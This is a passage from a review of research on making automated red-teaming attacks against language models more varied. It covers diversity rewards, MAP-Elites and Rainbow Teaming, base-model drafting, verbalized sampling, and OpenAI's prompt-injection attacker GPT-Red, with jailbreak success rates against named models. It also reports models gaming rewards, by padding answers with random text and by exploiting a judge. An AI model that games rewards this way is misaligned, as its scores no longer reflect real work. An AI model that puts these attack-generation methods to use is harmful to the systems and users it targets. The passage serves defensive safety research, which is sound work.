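This threshold stops the attacker from being rewarded for failed attacks, but the attacker can still earn diversity rewards by padding successful ones. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model that earned one reward for correct answers to school mathematics problems and another for diversity. The model learned to give the correct answer and then add random text. When the researchers scaled the diversity reward by how closely the response matched the question, the model switched to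 random text that was superficially related to the question. The problem disappeared when a reward model graded the entire response. A red-team judge usually grades the target's reply, so a padded attack that works will pass unless the judge grades the attack too.

### More techniques or more wordings

Most of these trials measured wording and embedding distance, so they cannot show whether the attackers learned new techniques. The GFlowNet objective also does not favor an even spread over techniques. If one technique has 900 working versions and another has 100, all equally rewarded, an ideal GFlowNet uses the first technique 90% of the time. *Active Attacks* (2025) measures the distance between attacks by category of harm, which shows whether they elicit different harms but not whether they use different techniques.

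Researchers who read the attacks reported mixed results. Zhao and colleagues noticed that DiveR-CT had learned to request humour, satire and sarcasm, which are arguably variations on one comic framing. With a different classifier, it also found attacks on cybersecurity topics that the baselines missed, though this shows variety in topic and not necessarily in technique. Beutel and colleagues thought the curiosity-driven attacks looked fairly similar, whatever their scores, and saw more real variation between attempts with the style reward. Padmakumar and colleagues had expected their diversity term to produce more creative attacks but could not identify any new features.

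CoFiBreak provides the best evidence that diversity rewards lead attackers to additional techniques. After entropy controls failed, Bullwinkel and colleagues had concluded that an attacker probably needs a reward defined over strategies or meaning, and CoFiBreak uses both. A model labels the techniques in each turn of an attack conversation, and the attacker is rewarded more for techniques that are rare among its other attempts at the same goal. It is also rewarded more for embeddings that differ once the goal is removed.

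Song and colleagues then counted techniques using a separate list of 397 entries that the reward had not used. At equal numbers of successful attacks, CoFiBreak used 1.9 times as many techniques as SEMA against GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many against Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro. SEMA is a good baseline because both attackers trained against the same target with the same reward for success. CoFiBreak's success rate was generally no lower than SEMA's. On AdvBench, it broke Claude Opus 4.6 on 71.0% of goals within ten attempts, against SEMA's 24.4%, though SEMA did better on GPT-5-mini, with 26.9% against 20.0%.

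Like the PIAtlas counts, CoFiBreak's technique count may include techniques that made no difference. Its reward for rare techniques encourages this, because the attacker can add a neglected technique to one turn while the rest of the conversation relies on one that already works. Removing each technique in turn and rerunning the attack would show which ones mattered. Song and colleagues also tested versions of CoFiBreak without each of the diversity rewards, but reported only success and embedding distance for them, so it is unclear whether the extra techniques came from the reward for rare techniques or the one for distant embeddings.

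## Trials of quality-diversity search

A diversity reward encourages an attacker to differ from its earlier attacks but doesn't specify what to try instead. Quality-diversity search starts from a set of categories and keeps the best attack found in each. In most versions, a model rewrites stored prompts while its weights stay fixed, so its output can't narrow from being trained to produce successful attacks. Pretraining and post-training may already have limited the range of prompts it writes, however.

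### The MAP-Elites algorithm

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the algorithm behind most of this work, using examples such as robot design. The user chooses a score, such as a robot's speed, and a few features to vary, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges or categories produces a grid, and each cell of the grid holds at most one solution, called its elite. The search then runs as follows:

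1. Generate some random solutions, score them and place each in the cell that matches its features. If two fall into the same cell, keep the one with the higher score.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of its elite.
3. Score the copy and find its cell.
4. Store the copy if the cell is empty or if it beats the current elite. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

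Take a grid with two risk categories (fraud and hate speech) and three attack styles (role play, slang and false authority). The scores here are invented and run from 0 for a safe reply to 1 for a clearly unsafe one. The search starts with three prompts. Two are role plays about fraud that score 0.4 and 0.3, so only the first stays. The third uses slang to elicit hate speech and scores 0.2. Five rounds might go like this:

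| Round | Parent | Cell of the new prompt | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud, role play (0.4) | Fraud, authority | 0.6 | Fills an empty cell |
| 2 | Fraud, authority (0.6) | Fraud, role play | 0.7 | Replaces the elite at 0.4 |
| 3 | Fraud, role play (0.7) | Fraud, role play | 0.65 | Discarded |
| 4 | Fraud, role play (0.7) | Hate speech, role play | 0.5 | Fills an empty cell |
| 5 | Hate speech, slang (0.2) | Fraud, slang | 0.1 | Fills an empty cell |

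The grid now contains these elites:

| | Role play | Slang | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Hate speech | 0.5 | 0.2 | empty |

In round 3, the search discards the second-best attack of the whole run because its cell already has a better one, while in round 5 it keeps the worst. In round 2, the best role play about fraud comes from an attack in another cell. Mouret and Clune give such indirect paths through other cells as a reason to search all the cells together instead of one at a time.

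Five of the six cells are filled, so coverage is 83%. The *QD-score* is the sum of the elites' scores, which is 2.1 here. This sum can never fall during a search, because a new solution enters only if it improves its cell (*GAE*, 2026). But if a reply must score at least 0.5 to count as unsafe, only three of the six cells contain a working attack. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) therefore reports the share of cells visited separately from the share with a successful attack.

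### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first major application of quality-diversity search to language models. Its grid crosses ten risk categories with ten attack styles, such as role play, misspellings and emotional manipulation. In each round, the system picks a stored prompt at random and separately chooses a cell for the new prompt, favouring cells where attacks are still weak. An assistant version of Llama 2 70B then rewrites the stored prompt twice, once to fit the risk category and once to fit the style. The system discards the result if its wording is too close to the original's, which happened about 24% of the time. Otherwise, the target model replies to the new prompt, and a judge (also Llama 2 70B) compares that reply with the one drawn by the cell's current elite. The judge votes several times, with the order of the two replies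 swapped, and the system stores the prompt that drew the more harmful reply.

After 2,000 rounds, all 100 cells contained a prompt. GPT-4 rated about 92% of the attacks as successful against the Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B assistants, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The system chooses the cell first, so a prompt's position on the grid shows what the rewriting model was told to write, which may not be what it wrote. Llama Guard, a second classifier, checked whether replies fell into the intended risk category and rated 95% of the attacks against Llama 2 as successful. Neither GPT-4 nor Llama Guard checked the attack style.

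Success was much rarer when the goals were specific. Samvelyan and colleagues also wrote ten prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public collection. With four replies to each prompt, at least one attack worked for 41 behaviours according to Llama Guard, but for only 7 according to the benchmark's own classifier. PAIR, which repeatedly reworks a prompt for a single goal, used the same rewriting model and twice as many prompts, but succeeded on only 11 behaviours according to Llama Guard and 1 according to the benchmark's classifier. Its prompts were also more alike, with a Self-BLEU of 0.74 compared with 0.51.

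The same method can generate test questions. Samvelyan and colleagues searched a grid of topic, question word and length for trivia questions that the 7B version of Llama 2 answered wrongly and the 70B version answered correctly. In this trial, reusing earlier successes made the set more varied. The search filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% when the model wrote each question from scratch, and its questions overlapped less in wording (0.50 against 0.60).

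The researchers tested whether the attacks were useful for training by running the search 15 times against Llama 2 7B and fine-tuning the model to refuse 1,200 of the resulting 1,500 prompts. The attack success rate on the other 300 fell from 92% to 0.3%, and the model's scores on two capability tests each fell by less than one percentage point. But a new search against the fine-tuned model still ended with a 39% success rate. This is the better estimate of how vulnerable the model remained, because the 300 held-out prompts came from the same rewriting model and the same categories as the training prompts. The experiment didn't include a model trained on less varied attacks, so it doesn't show how much the variety contributed.

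### Attackers that specialise in part of the grid

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, apply the grid to training attackers instead of storing prompts. Their grid has 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. They start four attackers from GPT-2, a small base model, and give each attacker some of the styles. An attacker receives a cell as its instruction, and its reward is

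reward = P(intended risk category) · P(intended style) · unsafe score

Judge models estimate all three factors, so an attack that draws a very harmful reply still scores low if it used the wrong style. The system also stores the strongest attacks in each cell for later training. Every 400 steps, it reassigns the styles so that each attacker gets the ones it already produces most often.

The table gives coverage, with the QD-score in brackets. The highest possible QD-score is 154.

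| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% (32.1) | 66% (53.2) | 46% (60.0) |
| Trained for success only | 58% (64.2) | 58% (63.9) | 68% (81.2) |
| Supervised fine-tuning with cell labels | 75% (64.0) | 83% (66.3) | 82% (101.1) |
| GFlowNet | 74% (80.2) | 75% (77.0) | 80% (101.3) |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% (102.2) | 98% (93.9) | 98% (130.2) |

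Coverage here includes cells whose best attack failed, so judging success requires the QD-score. Dividing the QD-score by the number of filled cells gives the average score of the best attack in each cell. On Llama 3.1, that average is about 0.69 for the specialised attackers and 0.70 for the GFlowNet. The specialised attackers' advantage on that model therefore comes entirely from filling more cells.

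Part of the gain came from the cell labels. Adding them to supervised fine-tuning raised coverage from 60–73% to 75–83%, about level with the GFlowNet before any reinforcement learning. The number of specialists mattered less. Against Gemma, two attackers covered 96% of the grid, and four and eight both covered 98%.

Rainbow Teaming filled its whole grid in the original study but only 40% to 66% of the grid in Wang and colleagues' study. The studies used different grids, targets, starting prompts and labelling methods. Wang and colleagues placed each attack according to what judges found in the prompt and reply, rather than the instruction used to generate it. Some of the full coverage in the original study may therefore consist of prompts that missed their assigned style.

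The specialised attackers had an advantage in this comparison because GPT-4.1 judged style both in their reward and in the final measurement. Wang and colleagues checked this by having another model, Qwen3.6-35B, relabel the styles. The attackers' lead over the GFlowNet in QD-score was then 18 to 26 points, compared with 17 to 29 before, so it did not come only from learning how GPT-4.1 labels styles. However, the attackers had still trained on the same 11 styles that the test counted.

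### Species instead of a grid

A grid requires someone to choose the categories. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, instead group prompts into species by their similarity to one another. The search takes parents from different species so that one successful lineage doesn't take over. A species that stops improving can no longer supply parents.

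The study compared two measures of similarity between prompts, embedding distance and a model's estimate of whether each prompt logically implies the other. It also compared two ways of grouping prompts into species. With leader-based grouping, a prompt joins a species if it is close enough to the species' best member. With density-based grouping, it can join by being close to other members, so a chain of neighbours may connect two prompts that have little in common.

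Each search started from the same 50 prompts and evaluated 2,000, with ten runs per method. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated the attacks and served as the target, and an OpenAI moderation model scored the replies.

| Method | Median score of the 50 best prompts | Median number of species |
|---|---|---|
| No species | 0.60 | none |
| Embeddings, leader-based | 0.69 | 89 |
| Embeddings, density-based | 0.80 | 55 |
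| Implication, leader-based | 0.63 | 60.5 |
| Implication, density-based | 0.80 | 2 |

The 50 best prompts became more alike in meaning under every method as the search went on, and neither density-based nor leader-based grouping consistently slowed this loss of diversity. The density-based methods had higher median scores than the leader-based ones, but the runs varied so much that the confidence intervals for the difference included zero. High scores did not indicate a varied population, since one of the two top-scoring methods had nearly collapsed into two species.

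The topics of the strongest attacks did differ. Among prompts scoring at least 0.9, the density-based method with embeddings had 21 species on 20 topics. With implication as the measure, 70 ungrouped prompts covered only seven topics, and 34 of them descended from a single starting prompt about one kind of database attack. Researchers who form groups automatically therefore still have to choose what counts as different, but they do so by setting a similarity measure and a threshold instead of listing categories.

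### Comparisons with simpler searches

Mouret and Clune note that MAP-Elites is unnecessary if a searcher can go directly to any cell, because it can then simply try every cell in turn. Rainbow Teaming is close to this case, since its rewriting model takes the desired cell as an instruction.

Shihab and Afrin tested this on process reward models, which score each step of a worked solution. An attack succeeds if it turns a correct solution into a wrong one and still raises the score. On a grid of 25 cells, with 45 attempts per solution, MAP-Elites found successful attacks in 40% of the cells. Random changes and trying every cell both reached 48%, while a search for the single strongest attack reached 12%. Keeping attacks from many cells helped, but the evolutionary part of the algorithm added nothing on such a small grid.

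Quality-diversity search may be more necessary for larger or harder searches. *Diverse Prompts* (2025) reports that, on ordinary task prompts, MAP-Elites covered more than 60% of the feature space with good prompts in 21 of 28 runs, while random search did so in 6.

In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into a grid of 625 cells by how indirect the request is and how much authority the user claims. Each method had 15,000 queries per target model. On Llama 3 8B, MAP-Elites filled 63% of the cells and PAIR filled 61%. On GPT-OSS-20B, MAP-Elites filled 36% and PAIR filled 63%, but MAP-Elites found harmful replies in 146 cells, twice as many as PAIR's 73. On GPT-5-Mini, MAP-Elites filled 72% of the cells, its highest coverage of the three models, but none of those cells contained a reply above the threshold for harm.

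### Copies in different cells

Mouret and Clune promise diversity only along the dimensions the user chooses, and those dimensions can overlap. Rainbow Teaming lists hypotheticals and historical scenarios as separate styles, although many of both would probably count as hypothetical framing in Tava's classification. It also lists slang, misspellings and uncommon dialects as separate styles, although all three mainly change the surface of the text.

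One attack can therefore fill several cells with minor edits. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter that rejects rewrites resembling their parents, the attack success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU, which measures how similar the prompts are to one another, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The prompts became much more alike even though the grid had as many labels as before. The filter is only a partial solution because it compares only a prompt's wording with its parent's, so a reworded copy of the same technique can pass.

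*T-MAP* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that use tools such as email, also warns against relying on coverage. It compared prompts written in one go for each of 64 cells with prompts evolved by a search modelled on Rainbow Teaming. The evolved prompts overlapped more in wording (a Self-BLEU of 0.45 against 0.33) and were no further apart in meaning. Yet they exposed more ways for the agents to do harm, leading them through an average of 12.8 different harmful sequences of actions, compared with 1.2 for the prompts written in one go. Much of that increase probably comes from the evolved prompts succeeding more often.

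The rewriting model may also limit variety within a cell. Samvelyan and colleagues used only assistant models to rewrite prompts, as did Shelar and Desell, so their results cannot show whether a base model would have produced more techniques.

### The judge and the worst cell

The judge determines which attack survives in each cell, so its errors accumulate in the grid. Samvelyan and colleagues tried using Llama Guard's score instead of comparing replies. Llama Guard then rated more of the final attacks as successful, but GPT-4 rated fewer, which suggests that the search had exploited Llama Guard. The score also reached its maximum, after which the search made few further changes. In a separate test on cybersecurity prompts, the automatic judge counted every attack as successful, while a human expert accepted 80% to 94%.

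Even with a perfect judge, high coverage can leave a large risk. Shihab and Afrin prove that the share of repaired cells puts no limit on how bad the worst remaining cell can be. They illustrate this with a simulated grid of 576 cells whose flaws they knew in advance. After they repaired every cell the search had reached, which was 82% of the grid, the worst remaining flaw was 95% as severe as the worst original one. At 96% coverage, it was 62% as severe. Damianakis and Psounis's inequality for untested classes of attack therefore also applies within a grid.

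Shihab and Afrin also provide the comparison missing from Rainbow Teaming's training experiment. Training on attacks from the MAP-Elites grid reduced the number of test problems on which their attacks succeeded from 8 of 54 to between 2 and 4, depending on the run. Training on attacks from random search, from trying every cell, or from keeping only the strongest attacks reduced it to 2. The grid's attacks therefore had no advantage as training data, though this was a weak test because they all used the same trick of adding plausible verification steps. A grid containing several techniques might have done better.

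### Research ideas and programs

Some systems use the same algorithm to search for research programs. *GAE* describes OpenEvolve, in which a language model edits programs stored on a grid. The system divides the programs into separate populations, called islands, and only occasionally moves programs between islands, so that one early success doesn't spread to every island.

In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), models wrote designs that specify what a learning agent observes and how it earns rewards. The search sorted these designs into cells by the number of observations and the length of the reward code's structure. With 30 candidates per run, it typically filled 15 to 20 cells, so it didn't spend the whole run refining one design. However, two designs based on the same idea could land in different cells because one was longer.

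*QD-Rec* (2026) comes closer to hypothesis generation. It evolves an archive of recommendations, which it treats as hypotheses, and a model checks whether each new one differs from its nearest neighbours. Across eight scenarios, the archive kept growing, but its semantic diversity changed little after about 100 evaluations. According to *QD-Rec*, the new hypotheses probably filled gaps within the region that the archive already covered.

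A flat curve of this kind doesn't prove that the search had stopped finding new hypotheses, because mean pairwise distance measures spread, not the number of different items. Points placed at random on a line one metre long are about 33 centimetres apart on average, whether there are 20 of them or 200. *QD-Rec*'s search may therefore have kept finding distinct hypotheses within the same range. A wider range may matter more to a laboratory that wants alternatives to its current approach.

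The number of evaluations required is a further obstacle for scientific hypotheses. Rainbow Teaming needs thousands of judgements to improve its elites, which is feasible when a model can score a reply in seconds. A laboratory cannot test hypotheses that quickly, so it would have to fill the grid using predicted quality. Experts' predictions were a weak guide in Si and colleagues' trial, so the elite in each cell might not be the idea most worth testing.

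## Trials of base-model sampling and of prompts that ask for variety

A red team or laboratory that can't retrain a model can still choose which model generates its drafts and how to prompt it. Neither choice requires the thousands of evaluations that an evolutionary search uses. Most trials of these remedies used stories, product ideas or training data, so their results apply to attacks and hypotheses only by inference.

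### Base models as a source of drafts

In *BARE*, each prompt contained three real examples, such as school mathematics problems with worked answers, and the base version of Llama 3.1 70B continued with a new one. The assistant version also wrote new items from three examples.

The table gives the average cosine similarity between items in each set and the results of a realism test. The percentages show how often a strong model failed to pick out one generated item among three real ones. Random guessing would fail 75% of the time.

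| | Similarity, assistant | Similarity, base | Realism, assistant | Realism, base | Realism, base then refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 0.450 | 0.350 | 85% | 74.5% | 81% |
| Newsgroup messages | 0.256 | 0.162 | 82% | 78% | 93% |
| School mathematics | 0.421 | 0.313 | 51% | 44% | 54% |
| Coding questions | 0.389 | 0.468 | 49% | 57% | 64% |

The base model's items were less alike than the assistant's in three of the four sets, even though it ran at a lower temperature (0.7 versus 1.0). In the fourth set, the base model copied phrases from its examples, which made its coding questions both more alike and more realistic. Its items in the other three sets were less convincing than the assistant's. Part of that gap may come from the test, since a typical email can look more real than an unusual one that somebody actually sent.

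*BARE* therefore adds a second step, in which an assistant improves each draft separately without changing its theme. In one draft, 45 children had to travel in buses that held 23 each, and the base model answered that the school needed one bus and a van. The assistant reworded the question to rule out other vehicles and corrected the answer to two buses. Refinement made every set more realistic and barely changed the similarity between items. The similarity scores are based on embeddings, so they don't show whether the mathematics problems required different skills. The base model's wider range of newsgroups is better evidence of variety in substance.

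The researchers also trained a small model on 1,000 generated mathematics problems and tested it on 500 real ones. Without this training, it solved 21.8% of them.

| Source of the training problems | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Assistant | 17.8% |
| Base model | 22.4% |
| People | 26.6% |
| Assistant, refined by an assistant | 25.4% |
| Base model, refined by an assistant | 29.8% |
| Assistant, refined by GPT-4o | 30.8% |
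| Base model, refined by GPT-4o | 35.8% |

*BARE* reports a 101% improvement over data from assistants alone, comparing the last row with the first. But the assistant's drafts reached 30.8% after GPT-4o refined them, so the base model accounts for only 5 of the 18 points gained. A 5-point difference on 500 test questions could be due to chance, although the base model also did better with the other refiner.

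The method needs two generations per item instead of one. Its advantage disappeared once the researchers had about 100 real examples, because they could then show the assistant a different set of three each time. A red team with a large collection of past attacks may therefore get similar variety from an assistant by rotating which ones it shows as examples.

There is little evidence that base models write more varied attacks. Neither Perez and colleagues nor *ASTPrompter* compared a base model's range of techniques with an assistant's. The argument for using base models to draft hypotheses also relies on results from other tasks. Having an assistant refine the drafts could even hurt red teaming, because it might refuse to improve an attack or remove the odd wording that made it work. A team could skip refinement and let the judge discard bad drafts, but it would then have to generate and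 judge many drafts that fail.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues proposed a prompting method called verbalized sampling as a remedy for typicality bias. The user asks an assistant for several answers in one reply, each with a probability. For example, the user may ask for five stories about a bear, sampled at random either from everything the model might write or only from those with a probability below 0.10.

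Zhang and colleagues reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical reply to any request. A request for one joke therefore gets the most typical joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a set of jokes with probabilities is a varied set, which they argue resembles what the model learned in pretraining. When they asked directly for a US state, 95% of the answers were California. Asking for states with probabilities gave an average over ten trials that was close to how often each state appears in a public collection of pretraining text.

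Matching the pretraining distribution isn't ideal for a red team, because techniques that are rare in text would stay rare and any convergence in the base model would remain. Asking only for improbable answers may help. Lowering the probability limit in the prompt made Gemini 2.5 Flash's poems, stories and jokes more varied.

The table shows mean embedding distance as a percentage, averaged over several models.

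| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Five with probabilities, after step-by-step reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Asking for five answers at once accounts, on its own, for most of the improvement from verbalized sampling: 66% for poems, 59% for stories and 89% for jokes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, also got their most varied sets of answers by requesting them all in a single reply.

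Human raters saw more benefit from asking for probabilities, at least for stories. They scored pairs of stories from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and the averages were 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for verbalized sampling. In the printed examples, single requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" produced three versions of a woman called Elara vanishing and leaving a cold bed, while verbalized sampling produced an email from a departing friend, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapsed during a song.

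A model judge rated the poems about as highly as poems from single requests, although smaller models lost some quality. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The prompt requires little extra computation for the same number of answers, but quality drops if one reply contains too many answers.

Verbalized sampling also recovered only part of the diversity lost in post-training. On poems, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a diversity of 45.4%. After preference optimisation, the Tülu 3 model built on it scored 10.8% with single requests and about 30% with verbalized sampling.

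The evidence on generated test questions is weaker. The Decoder's *Verbalized sampling is a simple prompt technique* reports that training on more varied mathematics problems raised models' accuracy from 32.8% to 37.5%. This result measures how useful the problems are for training, not how many faults they would expose in a test. The mathematics items in Tan and colleagues' trial also differed mostly in surface details.

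### Personas and revision

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) reports that 2024 work on product ideas by Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch found the largest gains from persona and chain-of-thought prompts. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as somebody else, such as Steve Jobs. The chain-of-thought prompt asks the model for short idea titles, then has it make them bolder and more distinct before expanding them.

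Deng and colleagues suggest why each prompt works. People start from different places because each knows different things, which the researchers call *knowledge partitioning*. A model learns a single distribution from everybody's text, so separate sessions tend to start from the same place. Within a session, early ideas then make later ones more similar to them, an effect called *fixation* that also occurs in people.

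Deng and colleagues asked 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions for ten fitness product ideas each, requested one at a time. A model sorted the ideas by context, psychological need and product form, which allows 810 combinations. The researchers preferred this to comparing ideas with embeddings, which scored the similarity of a smart kettlebell and a smart skipping rope at 0.71, but that of two people's nearly identical advice about eating fruit at only 0.37.

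| | Combinations among 990 ideas | New categories per additional idea |
|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 89 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, creative personas | 164 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 208 | 0.88 |

The creative personas were fitness entrepreneurs. The ordinary ones were a random sample from a large collection and included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. Ordinary personas made the sessions differ more from one another, but each session explored less, as the last column shows.

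The chain-of-thought prompt reduced fixation. In a second study with 83 sessions per condition, it raised the number of combinations from 85 to 152 without personas. With ordinary personas, the total reached 240, compared with 196 for people. The same procedure did not improve people's results.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of revision, because the model wrote all ten ideas in one reply when it revised them and one at a time when it didn't. In a check with ideas written one at a time, revision still helped, but it added less to the effect of personas.

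The categories are based on meaning, so the ideas themselves became more varied. However, Deng and colleagues did not test whether the ideas were useful, and a randomly chosen persona could easily lead to products that nobody wants. The revision step also requires generating extra text for each session, and they did not report how much.

These prompts may matter more for newer models. Ten first ideas from people covered 14.3 categories on average, ten from GPT-4o covered 8.7, and ten from the newer gpt-5.6-sol covered 4.2. The minimum is 3, when all ten ideas fall into the same categories. Deng and colleagues suggest that recent post-training may be responsible, but they did not compare base models.

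Giving an attacker a persona might change the cover story of an attack but not the technique. Similarly, *BARE* found that personas made mathematics problems less alike mainly by changing incidental details.

### Planning before parallel generation

Revision works because the model has its other ideas in context, but parallel calls have no access to one another's output. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, compared ways to make such calls produce different ideas. They used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate pools of 150 short stories, slogans or unusual uses for everyday objects.

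The method that used the fewest extra tokens added a sentence to the prompt asking the model to make its answer stand out from others that might be generated for the same task. It raised mean embedding distance by 0.04 to 0.06 and used about 10% more tokens.

A planning step increased diversity much more. In one call, the researchers asked the model for five broad directions, then divided the 150 answers evenly among those directions. Combined with the extra sentence, planning raised mean distance by 0.17 for GPT-5.4, 0.25 for Claude and 0.13 for Gemini. For GPT-5.4, it used 1.6 times as many tokens as the plain request.

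Ibrahim and colleagues also tried generating a first pool of answers, then showing each call its own earlier answer and two others and asking for something different. With GPT-5.4, this increased mean distance about as much as planning but used 3.7 times as many tokens as the plain request. Across the three models, it was better at separating each answer from its nearest neighbour, so it may suit a team that mainly wants to avoid near-copies. Showing every call the same three earlier answers worked less well, probably because it moved all the new answers away from the same points without separating them from one another.

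Automatic quality scores generally rose, but they are weak evidence that the ideas were better. The scores for stories and object uses rated creativity, and the slogan score rewarded phrases that other slogans did not repeat, which is close to what the prompts asked for. No human judged the results. The diversity measures relied on embeddings, which cannot fully separate substance from wording, although answers written for different directions probably do differ in subject.

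In red teaming, the five directions would work like the categories in a quality-diversity grid, except that the model would choose them. The search would miss any technique the model left out of its plan, and an assistant might leave out the subjects it refuses to write about.

### Temperature

Raising the temperature takes no extra compute, but it does little to vary the substance of outputs. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that outputs stayed similar in meaning even at high temperatures, and that the markers used to format a chat reduced their diversity further. In Deng and colleagues' study, a higher temperature did not close the gap between GPT-4o and people. In *BARE*, changing the temperature hardly affected the usefulness of an assistant's data. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) also notes that existing sampling rules often fail to recover meaningful diversity.

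Suppose, for example, that an assistant begins a story with the same opening 99% of the time, and ten alternatives share the other 1% equally. At a temperature of 2, that opening still has a probability of 76%. Later in the story, one suitable word has a probability of 90%, and 1,000 unsuitable words share the remaining 10% equally. The same temperature cuts the suitable word's probability to 9%. The text becomes incoherent while most stories still begin the same way, much as Janus saw with text-davinci-002.

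Smaller increases in temperature can add to the effect of a better prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, and verbalized sampling consistently gave a better balance of diversity and quality than single requests.

### Mixing models

Liu and colleagues tested whether several models together give a wider range of answers than one. They asked 18 open models from four families for 50 answers to each question and scored the results by

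diversity coverage = (total quality of the distinct answers) / (highest possible total for 50 answers)

Two answers counted as distinct only if a classifier labeled them as different in meaning, not just in wording. The table gives results for questions from users' conversations with chatbots. The *router* in the third row is a small classifier that predicts from the question which model will do best.

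| Source of the 50 answers | Distinct answers | Average quality of distinct answers | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model overall | 42.6 | 2.9 | 23.8% |
| Best two models overall, 25 each | 39.1 | 3.2 | 23.8% |
| Model chosen by the router | 38.1 | 3.5 | 26.3% |
| Best model for each question | 38.8 | 4.4 | 33.0% |
| Best pair for each question | 40.7 | 4.5 | 35.8% |

None of the alternatives gave more distinct answers than the best single model. Diversity coverage rose because the distinct answers were better, which is useful but doesn't add variety. The results in the last two rows also can't be achieved in practice, because they require running all 18 models on every question and picking the highest scores afterwards, which are partly due to luck. The router avoids running every model, but its advantage over the best single model was not statistically significant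 on a second set of questions.

Mixing models adds little variety when they favour the same attack families. In the earlier example, an attacker uses one of ten families 79% of the time and finds 4.4 families on average in 20 attacks. Giving half the attacks to a second model that uses the families in the same proportions leaves that average unchanged. If the second model favours a different family but is just as narrow, the pair finds about 5.0 families, because both models still rarely use the other eight.

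Different models often share their most frequent outputs, as Parikh's census and Chen and colleagues' study found. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites further work in which panels of models gave similar answers to open-ended questions. Before paying for a second attacker, a red team could test a small sample of its attacks and count the successful techniques that the first attacker missed.

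## Reports from laboratories that use automated red teaming

Besides prompting or combining models, the companies that build the leading ones can train an attacker on a very large scale and use its attacks to train their next model. OpenAI described the variety problem in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, which introduced Beutel and colleagues' method. The company wrote that automated red teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that did not work. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since reported how they test and train models against prompt injection. They have access that outside researchers lack, but they choose what to measure and publish.

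### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its own models. It started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model. Open experiments on attacker training have used far less.

In each training episode, GPT-Red gets a harmful goal, such as leaking a private file, and one place where it may plant text, such as a search result or the body of an email. It drafts an attack, tries it on the target, revises it based on what the target did, and then submits a final version. Automatic checks set the reward to zero if the attack changes anything a real attacker could not reach. Otherwise, GPT-Red earns a reward when the target carries out the harmful goal, and the target earns one for resisting and finishing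 its original task.

Wallace and colleagues state three aims for their attacker, which are valid attacks, variety and an ability to handle new situations, but they describe no reward for variety. They want the attacker not to collapse to a single style, even for the same goal in the same environment, so that developers can spend a lot of computing power training a model against one attacker instead of building many specialised ones.

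Their early attackers often did collapse. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues found that adding many defenders helped, especially defenders that resisted different types of attack. An invented example with three techniques and two defenders shows why:

| Technique | Success on defender 1 | Success on defender 2 | Average |
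|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% |

An attacker that can't tell the defenders apart should use C every time, so the second defender adds no variety. An attacker that can test a few drafts first should use A on one defender and B on the other, and will succeed 90% of the time. The benefit of many defenders depends on GPT-Red's ability to probe them. But if a fourth technique worked 95% of the time on both defenders, the attacker would do best to use only that one. Even without such a technique, two defenders give the attacker a reason to use only two techniques for a given goal, too few to cover a list of 34.

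Attacks can become more varied over time if the defender also learns. In smaller experiments by Wallace and colleagues, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, then recovered as the attacker found another. The attacker began with simple attempts to override earlier instructions and later used more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's reasoning.

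Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against defenders that did not learn. These attackers were more likely to collapse, and they did worse on defenders they had not trained against. This suggests that a learning defender reduces the loss of variety, a question that Tava's experiment left open, but Wallace and colleagues give no figures for the comparison. A learning defender does not prevent the loss entirely, since Tava's attackers faced one and still lost variety.

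### Evidence that GPT-Red's attacks vary

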